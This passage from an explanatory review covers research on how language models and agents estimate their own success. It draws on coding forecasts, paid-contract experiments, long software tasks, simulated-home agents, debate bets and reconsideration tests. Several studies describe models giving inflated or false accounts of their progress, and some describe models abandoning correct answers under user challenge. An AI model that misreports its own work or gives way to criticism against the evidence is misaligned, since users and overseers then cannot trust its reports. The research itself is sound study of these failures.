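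The human participants came through two of the researchers' accounts on X and may not be typical. They also answered the open-ended version of the questions first and the four-option version last, so earlier versions could help them with later ones. GPT-4 answered each version separately, so it had no such help. Although the researchers ran GPT-4 in December 2025, the model dates from 2023, so the results are more useful for explaining why studies of that generation disagree than for comparing current models with people.

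## Agents that are told of failures or work through long tasks

Cash and colleagues gave chatbots no feedback on their main-round answers, but software agents often get feedback about their failures. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands or searching the web, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Some results include an explicit error message, such as "file not found". Others contain only clues that something went wrong, which the agent has to notice for itself.

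Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut studied both situations in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025). In the first experiment, they asked models to forecast their success on short coding problems. In the second, they offered models paid contracts and told them how each one turned out. In the third, they had models re-estimate their chances of success throughout long software tasks. Every model was overconfident in all three experiments. Some made better decisions after failures, but none learned to state its confidence accurately.

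### Forecasts before starting

The short problems were the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench, a public set of coding tests. The researchers showed a model each problem, told it not to start solving yet, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. Separately, they had the model write the code. They tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise use it to solve the problem before giving its estimate.

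All the models expected to solve more problems than they did, even though the prompt described a later failure as a very costly mistake. Most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, and discrimination between solved and unsolved problems seemed to improve too. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, but several still discriminated better than most Claude models, as measured by AUROC.

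Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked for the same kind of advance estimate on unsolved problems. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. To list a conjecture, the model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving it. Over the next three weeks, copies of the model worked on all 100 using web search and calculation tools, and other copies reviewed the work.

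The researchers then removed 13 conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two that the model had solved while drawing up the list. Three had no clear true-or-false answer. In the other two, the wording left out a condition, and the model solved the problem as written instead of the one mathematicians cared about. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine, or 10.3%, so it was overconfident by 51 percentage points.

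| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time or the 0.09 from stating 10.3%. They were better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating the chance of solving each one. The AUROC was 0.71, and the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more included four of the nine that the model solved. But nine successes are few, and some of them used the same proof idea. When Khaitan and colleagues kept related problems together in their calculation of uncertainty, the plausible range for the AUROC was 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance. They also didn't record how much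 effort went into each conjecture, so extra work on those with high forecasts could explain part of the ranking's apparent accuracy.

The model chose its own problems, which could account for much of the 51-point figure. Suppose a model considers 1,000 conjectures and has a 10% chance of solving each. Its forecasts contain large random errors, so it gives 55% to 100 of them and 5% to the other 900. The average forecast is 10%, so the model isn't overconfident over the whole set. But if it lists only the conjectures with forecasts of 50% or more, it will state 55% for each and solve about 10% of them, so selection alone will have produced about 45 points of overconfidence.

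Having to list 100 conjectures may have added to the overconfidence. If the model couldn't think of 100 with a real chance of 50%, it had to include harder ones and still give them at least 50%. Almost half of the 87 forecasts were between 50% and 59%. The success rate was 10.3%, so the model would have been overconfident by about 40 points even if it had given every conjecture the minimum forecast.

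The result therefore doesn't show how the model would rate open conjectures in general, or whether it can recognise a hopeless one. It does apply when a mathematician asks the model which problems are worth trying, because the model would give a similar list. When it failed, the model often reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement that it couldn't prove. It reduced one conjecture, with a forecast of 85%, to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities and proved neither.

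### Nine contracts with known outcomes

In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, a model acted as a software contractor and received nine offers, one at a time, each for one BigCodeBench problem. It stated its chance of success on each problem and accepted or declined the offer. If it accepted, it wrote the code, gained $1 if the code was correct or lost $1 if it wasn't, and then learned the outcome and its total profit so far. All of this stayed in the conversation for later offers.

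If p is the chance of success, accepting a contract brings:

expected profit = p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) × $1

A contractor who cares only about average profit should therefore accept whenever p is above 0.5. Suppose a model's real chance of success is 40% but it states 70%. Accepting loses 20 cents on average, but the stated 70% implies an average gain of 40 cents, so a contract the model should decline looks worth accepting.

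The researchers built the contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They replaced a few problems for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Each model went through all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable contracts in a series of nine, so half of the contracts at every position were solvable, whatever had come before. On average, a model would make no profit by accepting every contract or by declining every contract, and would earn 50 cents per contract by accepting only the solvable ones.

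A model that accepted every offer and stated its success rate so far would average 50% confidence. Every model's average stayed above that, even on the ninth contract. But several models, most notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, earned much more by the end than at the start. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers, the same share that a model with perfect foresight would accept. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn more, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

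Sonnet 3.5 improved without getting better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Its AUROC didn't rise, and its average confidence fell much less than the share of contracts it accepted. In an invented example of how this can happen, a model gets ten offers, five of them solvable, and accepts only those with a stated confidence of at least 80%. It gives higher confidence to six offers, four of them solvable, and lower confidence to the remaining four offers.

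| | Confidence in the six | Confidence in the four | Average confidence | Accepted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any failures | 95% | 85% | 91% | 10 | $0 |
| After some failures | 85% | 75% | 81% | 6 | $2 |

The model lowers every confidence estimate by 10 points. It is still overconfident by 31 points, and its AUROC remains 0.70. But it now declines the four offers that are mostly unsolvable, so it benefits from its existing ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

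The example needs a threshold well above 50%, and the models behaved as if they had one. In an appendix, Barkan and colleagues estimated the stated confidence at which each model switched from declining to accepting, separately for each level of profit so far. A single threshold at each level correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The researchers treat the threshold as the point where a possible gain and a possible loss balance:

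p × (value of gaining $1) = (1 − p) × (value of losing $1)

At a threshold of 80%, losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse. The researchers conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions given their stated confidence, and that the poor decisions came from overconfidence. An earlier version of the paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attributed the higher profits to increased risk aversion and reported that overconfidence fell only slightly for most models.

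A model that accepts contracts only when its stated confidence is above 80% might be averse to risk, or it might be discounting its own figure. Its choices would look the same in both cases. If it is discounting the figure, it has learned more from its failures than its stated confidence suggests. The instruction to decline any contract the model wasn't confident about also gave it a reason to set a high threshold. Each model wrote its confidence and its decision one after the other on the same line, so it isn't surprising that the two agreed.

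The models were also told in the instructions that a failed contract "indicates that you were overconfident and should be more judicious in the future". The experiment therefore tests whether models can use feedback when told how to, which is easier than working it out alone. Even with this help, no model's average confidence fell to 50%. However, the feedback was limited to the fact that the code had failed at least one test, with no explanation, and models received no feedback on contracts they had declined.

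### Confidence during long software tasks

For the long tasks, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, leaving out one because of a technical fault. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls to find and fix a problem. After every call, the researchers asked the model for the probability that it would eventually succeed, and they asked again after it submitted its work. They told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than success. They did not tell the models whether they had succeeded, but the models could see the results of their own commands and tests.

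For most of the ten models, estimates did not improve with experience of a task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one to become substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models, which included o1 and versions of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet with reasoning switched on, did no better than the others.

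The Sonnet models' discrimination rose and then fell. Early on, their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, which set those tasks apart. Their confidence on the tasks they would fail rose more slowly but kept rising, until the two groups were harder to tell apart than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models separated the two groups better as they worked. The AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for only four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

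When a model finished a task early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to the end, so any change in the late-step averages comes only from tasks that were still running. These were probably harder than average. The rise in Sonnet's overconfidence may therefore reflect long, difficult tasks more than typical ones.

Newer models showed the opposite trend in a similar experiment. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success from the task alone, from the partial work at three points, and from the finished code.

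| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Confidence fell during the work and jumped back up once the code was complete. At the three-quarter point, Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident by 10 points. But the drop in confidence did not indicate that a task was going wrong. Average confidence on successful tasks stayed within five points of average confidence on failed ones, and Opus's confidence fell further on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points).

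Several differences could explain why Sonnet's confidence rose in one study and Opus's fell in the other. Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a second copy that only read the work. Kaddour and colleagues' prompt also asked this copy to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. The tasks and models differed too. The later stages of the work did not reliably show which attempts would fail in either study.

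Part of the difficulty is that success is still uncertain halfway through a task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer research questions by searching the web, with a confidence figure at every step. Halfway through, the figures barely separated runs that would succeed from runs that would fail, with an average AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.85 at the end. Compared with its average over the first 70% of a run, final confidence was 15 points higher when the answer was right and 6 points lower when it was wrong.

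The researchers attributed the weak early figures to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the models abandoned their line of search an average of 8.5 times per run. In one run, a model searched for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, the last of which produced a useful lead. It rose to 85% when the model opened the right person's page, and ended at 95%. The low early confidence was reasonable, but it applied to searches that the model later abandoned. The final result of a search may also be easier to judge than that of a coding task, because a web page can confirm an answer, while the model usually can't see the tests that decide whether its code is correct.

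### Silent failures and error messages

In software tasks, it is hard to tell afterwards which steps went wrong and whether the model noticed. This is easier in a simulated home, because the program tracks where every object is. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models control a character in furnished rooms and attempt the same 100 tasks, such as "close the room door, then sit down".

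In every round, the model received a picture of what the character could see, a written record of the visible objects, and the history of the run so far. Before acting, it answered three questions and gave a confidence for each:

- Which parts of the task are complete now?
- Did the last action make progress, change nothing, or undo something?
- Which parts will be complete at the end?

The simulator sometimes made an action fail without an error message. A door might not open, or the character might drop what it was holding. There were 17 kinds of these silent failures, and about half the runs contained at least one. The model could usually detect them from the next picture or the written record. The program did return an error when a model attempted something impossible, such as walking to a place the character couldn't reach.

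All eight models' confidence in the final outcome generally fell after an explicit error. It rose after a model reported that its last action had made progress, even when the report was false, though it rose less than after a true report. These comparisons cover cases where the model's forecast stayed the same and only its confidence changed. Forecasts stayed the same from one round to the next 87.5% of the time, and 90.9% of those unchanged forecasts predicted complete success.

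The damage was larger when a false report of progress came with a changed forecast. The share of the task the model expected to complete rose by 30.6 points on average, and its forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

In one run, the character dropped a piece of bread before eating it. The model saw an empty hand, concluded that the character had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence. But the bread was visible on the floor, and the record showed that the character was still as hungry as before. In another run, DeepSeek's model correctly reported progress when the character picked up a mop, then wrongly reported that nothing had changed when the character dropped it. It stated 99% confidence both times.

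The causes of false progress reports varied between models. In 71.3% of its false reports, GPT-6 Luna counted an action on the wrong object, such as eating an aubergine when the task was to eat bread. Most of GPT-6.1 Terra's false reports involved the right object but an unmet condition. These shares are approximate because GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the eight models, sorted the reports into categories.

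Late in a run, all the models overstated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 points, but their judgements of the final outcome improved. The table shows the ECE of those judgements before, during and after the work. The last column gives the AUROC for judging whether the latest action had made progress.

| Model | ECE before | ECE during | ECE after | AUROC for the latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
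| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Seven of the eight models were clearly better calibrated after the work than before it, and Terra was about the same. This is partly because they initially predicted almost complete success and lowered their predictions as problems appeared. A model's prediction of the final result can therefore become more realistic while its estimate of its progress becomes less accurate. The outcome gets easier to predict as fewer actions remain, but the model has more finished steps to check, and any of them may have been undone.

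False reports may also build on one another. In each round, a model reads a history that includes its own earlier reports, so a step it wrongly marked as progress appears there as fact. Yang and colleagues did not test this by removing the reports, so something else, such as an ambiguous picture, may cause both the false report and the rise in confidence.

One remedy is to check each part of the work against the record. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) used a model to break the claim "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims, such as "the repaired loop reaches every item". The model looked for evidence on each smaller claim, marked whether the evidence supported the claim, undermined it or left it unsettled, and then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers multiplied these probabilities together, which lowers the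 overall estimate whenever any claim is in doubt. Three claims at 90% give 73%. On three sets of agent tasks, the product was better calibrated than the confidence a model gave when asked about the whole run.

### Unnoticed errors and disclosed errors

In these experiments, models that didn't notice an error stayed as confident as before or became more confident, because they could count the failed step as progress. Telling them about their errors mostly lowered their confidence. So a chatbot that becomes more confident after doing badly without feedback, as Gemini did in the sketch game, may have taken its wrong answers for right ones, and might still become less confident if shown a list of its mistakes.

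However, being told about errors does not seem to help models much to work out which of their other answers are wrong. In the contracts, AUROC rose only slightly for most models and fell for several of the smaller ones. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar in a memory test, where models had to say whether they had seen or imagined word pairs from earlier in a conversation. Models that received corrections stated lower confidence overall, but their confidence in an individual answer did not depend on whether that answer was right.

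This is understandable, given how little the models had to learn from. Being told only that an answer was incorrect is good evidence that a model's confidence is too high in general, but poor evidence about which features of a problem lead to failure. The models had only nine contracts from which to learn those features, and they declined some of them. Training can use far more outcomes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the final result of each task to teach an agent what confidence to state at every step.

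None of the studies of agents told one group of models about an error and hid the same error from another. In the simulated home, the explicit errors came from impossible requests and the silent ones from sabotaged actions, so the two differed in more than whether the model saw an error message. In the contracts, every model received the outcomes along with repeated reminders to reflect on them, so the reminders alone could have caused some of the added caution. Running the same contracts with the outcomes withheld would show how much the feedback itself contributed.

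The contracts also don't show whether models stop repeating a mistake once they know about it. No sequence contained the same problem twice, and the researchers chose problems that the models consistently solved or consistently failed. The researchers measured how the models' confidence and decisions changed, but not whether their code improved. Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it turned down more of the work it couldn't do.

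## Experiments on why confidence is higher after answering

ChatGPT and Gemini raised their score estimates after all three tasks for which Cash and colleagues asked for estimates before and after, even though both models had scored lower than they predicted each time. Researchers have suggested several reasons why finishing a task might raise a model's confidence, or at least keep it from falling. Models may lack the sense of difficulty that people get from struggling with a question. They may favour answers presented as their own. Producing an answer or arguing for a position may also raise the estimate. An experiment bears on each idea, but most of these experiments measured confidence in single answers, not in a total score.

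### A missing sense of difficulty

People judge their own performance partly from indirect signs. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, sorted these signs, or cues, into three kinds:

- Intrinsic cues come from the material, such as one word being harder to memorise than another.
- Extrinsic cues come from the conditions, such as how long a person had to study the word.
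- Mnemonic cues come from the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind.

In Koriat's experiments, people studied pairs of items and judged how well they would remember them. The difficulty of a pair affected these judgements about as much as it affected later recall. Repeating the pairs or showing them for longer affected recall more than the judgements, so people gave too little weight to these extrinsic cues.

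In an earlier theoretical paper, Cash and Oppenheimer applied this scheme to chatbots. They argued that chatbots almost certainly have intrinsic cues, because a model can learn from its training text which kinds of question are hard. Chatbots almost certainly lack mnemonic cues, which depend on feelings. It is less clear whether they have extrinsic cues, though an instruction to take more time might work as one. On this view, a model has about as much information about its performance before a task as after it. That could explain why its estimate doesn't fall after a bad round, but not why it rises.

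Cash and colleagues argue that people detect gaps in their knowledge through mnemonic cues, such as struggling to remember a fact. This argument also implies that chatbots should compare worse with people on sketches and trivia than on predictions of future events. The 24 published comparisons, sorted by task, give this idea mixed support. All seven in which chatbots were less accurate than people came from the sketch and question-answering studies, as predicted, but none of the seven involved a Claude model.

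Claude Haiku's estimates became more accurate after both of its tasks, which is the clearest evidence that some models can improve their estimates after answering. But the estimates didn't rise and fall with its scores, so it may have become more cautious without detecting how hard the questions had been.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report something like difficulty. Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, attempted questions from 38 tasks. After each answer, they rated seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, their ability, how much effort the task took and how pleasant it was. Effort often predicted wrong answers better than confidence did. Using each model's most informative rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, although choosing the best rating after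 seeing the results exaggerates the gain.

The effort ratings seem to reflect more than the type of question. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks. The ratings also helped predict errors even after the researchers controlled for the length of the question and answer and an outside rating of the task's difficulty. This suggests that models have some information about how hard a task is for them in particular. Pleasantness, one of the ratings closest to a feeling, predicted almost nothing.

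Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the models were introspecting. A model that rates its effort after answering can reread what it wrote and may find signs of difficulty besides the answer's length. In a separate test, models reflected before answering and could decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct on 39% of the questions it chose to answer after reflecting on effort and 35% after reflecting on confidence, compared with 28% when it had to answer every question. Llama 3.3 70B did not benefit from reflecting on effort.

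### Answers that appear as the model's own

A language model receives a chat as one text, with markers that show which parts came from the user and which from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these markers to present the same answer either as the model's own or as part of the user's message. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right.

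The researchers tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each question, they presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, so three of every four answers were wrong. They measured confidence in three ways: the token probability of "true" when the model judged the answer, a stated percentage, and a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number.

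The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own. The first four rows are averages over the six open models. GSM8K is the set of simple maths problems mentioned earlier, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| | Token probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
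| MMLU, no options shown | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the average across models for the verbal scale on MMLU, but individual models varied widely. On that scale, Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident in its own answers, while Llama 3.1 70B was less than 3 points more so.

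The finding suggests that developers can improve calibration by putting a model's answer into a new user message and asking the model to rate it there. On MMLU, this reduced ECE by an average of 10, 18 and 26 percentage points for the three ways of asking. The method needs no retraining, but it doesn't remove the overconfidence. Since one option in four is right, a calibrated model's confidence would average 25% across the options. Depending on how the researchers asked, the models' confidence averaged between 50% and 79% when the answers appeared as their own, and between 34% and 61% when the answers appeared as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions harms calibration more than the chat format does.

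Models often agree too readily with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that sycophancy would have produced the opposite result, with more confidence in the user's answers. But this is a weak test of sycophancy, because the user only presented an answer and never claimed to believe it. Some of the effect may also come from the wording and not from the markers, because the researchers referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other when asking for a percentage.

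A more serious objection is that the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. In normal use this inference is reasonable, because a model usually gives the answer it rates most likely. The experiment may have made the inference unreliable by attributing to the models answers they would never have given.

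*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided this problem by using real answers. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again in a conversation that either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Some versions also included advice from a fictional second model. The researchers calculated confidence from the token probabilities of the two options, rescaled to match the model's accuracy, so these results don't concern stated confidence.

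Without any advice, the model had no new information when it answered again. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence in that answer stayed almost the same on average. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 points too high, and it never changed its answer. Across all kinds of advice, it changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible and 32.5% when they were hidden.

Further experiments tested why a visible answer has this effect:

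- **Copying.** The model might repeat whatever answer it sees. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's right answer with the wrong one. It rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it was still reading the question.
- **Trust in the conversation.** The model might trust text in front of it more than facts from its training. The researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in front of it too. The model still changed far fewer of its visible answers (17.2%) than its hidden ones (33.2%).
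- **Ownership.** The researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size. It then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, no clear difference.

The last result is the best evidence that ownership matters, because the same answer lost its influence once it was no longer presented as the model's own. GPT-4o, o1-preview and a larger Gemma model also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible, but most tests of the cause used the smaller Gemma model.

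### Asking for an estimate without an answer

If producing answers inflates confidence, a model that estimates its score without answering should be less overconfident. Xu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. They showed each model ten questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly. They collected the answers with a separate prompt.

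The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The researchers compared several other ways of asking, including the usual prompt, which asks for one answer and a confidence in it, and a quiz prompt, which asks the model to answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. The quiz is the fairer comparison because it also produces an estimate out of ten and differs mainly in having the model answer first. The table gives the average ECE across the nine combinations of subject and level.

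| | One answer with confidence | Estimate after ten answers | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0% | 24.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2% | 38.7% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |

These averages come from the paper's results for each subject. The paper's own column of averages swaps the figures for Claude and GPT-4o, so Xu and colleagues credit GPT-4o with a 58% reduction in ECE compared with the usual prompt. That was Claude's reduction, and GPT-4o's was 43%.

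Leaving out the answers helped mostly on the hardest questions. On expert questions, GPT-4o's ECE was 28% when it answered first and 16% when it didn't. On high-school and college questions, it was 13% and 12%. On easy questions, leaving out the answers could make calibration worse. Llama and Claude got about 90% of the college biology questions right, but their ECE rose from 5% and 8% with the quiz prompt to 17% when they didn't answer, because their estimates were too low.

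The method may simply make models state lower numbers, which would explain this pattern. Lower numbers improve calibration on hard questions and worsen it on easy ones, even if the model is no better at estimating its chances of being right. They may account for most of the effect in Llama and Claude, whose estimates stayed fairly flat across levels of difficulty. GPT-4o's estimates fell more steeply on harder questions when it didn't answer first, so they also seem to have reflected difficulty more.

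The largest effect came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. GPT-4o's estimate averaged 78% after answering ten questions and 25% without answering any, while its accuracy was 36% in both cases. When it gave a confidence with each answer, its confidence averaged 87% and it got 31% right. The paper reports an ECE of 6% for the estimate without answers, which can't be correct because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here. The result also comes from only 100 questions, or ten estimates. On 100 easier questions, of which GPT-4o got 74% right, average confidence was between 75% and 78% with all three methods.

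Xu and colleagues also asked the models to answer and estimate in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models were more confident as an expert and less confident as a layman, but their accuracy hardly changed. When the role specified gender, Llama and Claude gave lower estimates as a woman than as a man, while GPT-4o's estimates were nearly the same for both. The paper is inconsistent about race, describing the Asian role as the most confident in one place and as underconfident in another. A model's estimate therefore depends partly on whose performance it is supposed to be judging, which fits the results on ownership.

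Xu and colleagues say they don't know why separating the estimate from the answers helps. They suggest that recalling facts may dominate the process, so the model falls back on a standard high figure. Leaving out the answers doesn't always prevent overconfidence, since the models that forecast their success on short coding problems before writing any code were also overconfident.

### Arguing for a position

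In a debate, a model has to defend one side whether or not that side is right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates on policy questions between pairs of models drawn from a group of ten, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one it privately stated its chance of winning as a bet between 0 and 100. When it made its final bet, each model had seen every speech except its opponent's last one.

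The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the final speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with a bet of at least 75%. But only one side can win:

P(first side wins) + P(second side wins) = 100%

If both debaters bet 75% on winning, the bets add up to 150%, so at least one is too high. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so the success rate across both sides is exactly 50%, whoever the judges choose. The models were therefore overconfident by an average of 23 points after the first speech and 33 points at the end. Two careful debaters could occasionally both think they were slightly ahead, because each has yet to see the other's latest speech, but this can't explain the averages.

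This reasoning matters because the researchers couldn't reliably tell who had won. Their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. They also favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. A debater who knew this could reasonably bet 70% when opposing a motion and 30% when supporting one.

Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, after telling them that their opponent was equally capable. The average bet still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers added that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Part of that smaller rise may be recovery from very low first bets, because Gemini 2.0 Flash's first bets averaged 36%.

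The debates don't show that arguing caused the rise in confidence. Each model placed its first bet after writing a speech, so there is no measurement from before it started arguing. There was also no model that read a debate without taking part and estimated each side's chances at every stage. Without that comparison, the rise could come from the length of the conversation or from being asked repeatedly.

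When Prasad and Nguyen asked models to think about why they would win and also why their opponent could, the average bet rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 10 or 11 points in most of the other versions. This is the best evidence that arguing plays a role, because it suggests that models normally dwell on the case for their own side. But models may also have taken the instruction to consider losing as a hint to be less confident, which could explain the smaller rise.

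### Asking a model to reconsider

If answering makes a model more committed to its answer, the model should be reluctant to change it. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) tested this by asking GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 to "think again carefully" after each answer, whether or not it was right. One test used 250 logical arguments, each either valid or invalid.

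| | Right at first | Answers changed | Right after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 18% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 88% | 45% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 68% | 98% | 33% |

With only two options, changing an answer always turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Mistral changed nearly all its answers, so its accuracy fell from about two-thirds to about one-third. GPT-4 Turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers but also 83% of its right ones, so challenging it only when it was wrong would make it look better at correcting itself than it was.

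These models' stated confidence did not reflect this. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo stated a confidence of 100 for every answer on this test, and Mistral stated 95 or 100. Keeping an answer was a more useful sign that it was right. GPT-4 Turbo kept only 12% of its answers, about 30, but 93% of those were right.

The wording of the request also mattered. On a set of questions about cause and effect, Mistral changed 87% of its answers after the plain request, 71% when the researchers explained that they always ask for a second check, and 1% when they gave that explanation after first asking for a confidence score. The corresponding figures for GPT-4 Turbo were 61%, 50% and 33%. The models may have kept more answers in the last case because they had already given them high scores. The plain request may also have implied that the answer was wrong, so the models may have changed answers in response to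 criticism.

Kumaran and colleagues measured the effect of criticism more precisely, using advice from their invented second model. They told Gemma how accurate the adviser was, which makes it possible to calculate how far its confidence should have moved. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, then:

new confidence = p × (1 − a) / [p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a]

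Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

Gemma changed its answer much too easily when an adviser disagreed. When its first answer was hidden and the adviser was right 50% of the time, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its original confidence was above about 77%. Advice no better than a coin toss should have had no effect. With advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, that threshold rose to 92% and 96%. Overall, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far.

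Gemma was less likely to change its answer after opposing advice when it could see that answer, switching 39% of the time compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. The same model can therefore give its own answer too much weight when nobody challenges it and still abandon it too easily under challenge. This may be why models became more cautious after learning of their failures in the contract experiment, while chatbots that received no marks often became more confident.

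### Which explanations fit a rise after a poor round

In principle, ownership (higher confidence in an answer when it appears as the model's own) fits the rise best. When Cash and colleagues' chatbots made their first estimate, the conversation contained none of their main-round answers. After a round of questions, when they made their next estimate, it contained at least ten, all unchallenged. Ownership also raises confidence in wrong answers, so it could raise an estimate even after a round with very poor results. The two increases are also similar in size. In the sketch game, ChatGPT's estimate rose by 14 percentage points and Gemini's by 22, while GPT-5.2's confidence in single answers rose by 8 to 22 points when the answers appeared as its own.

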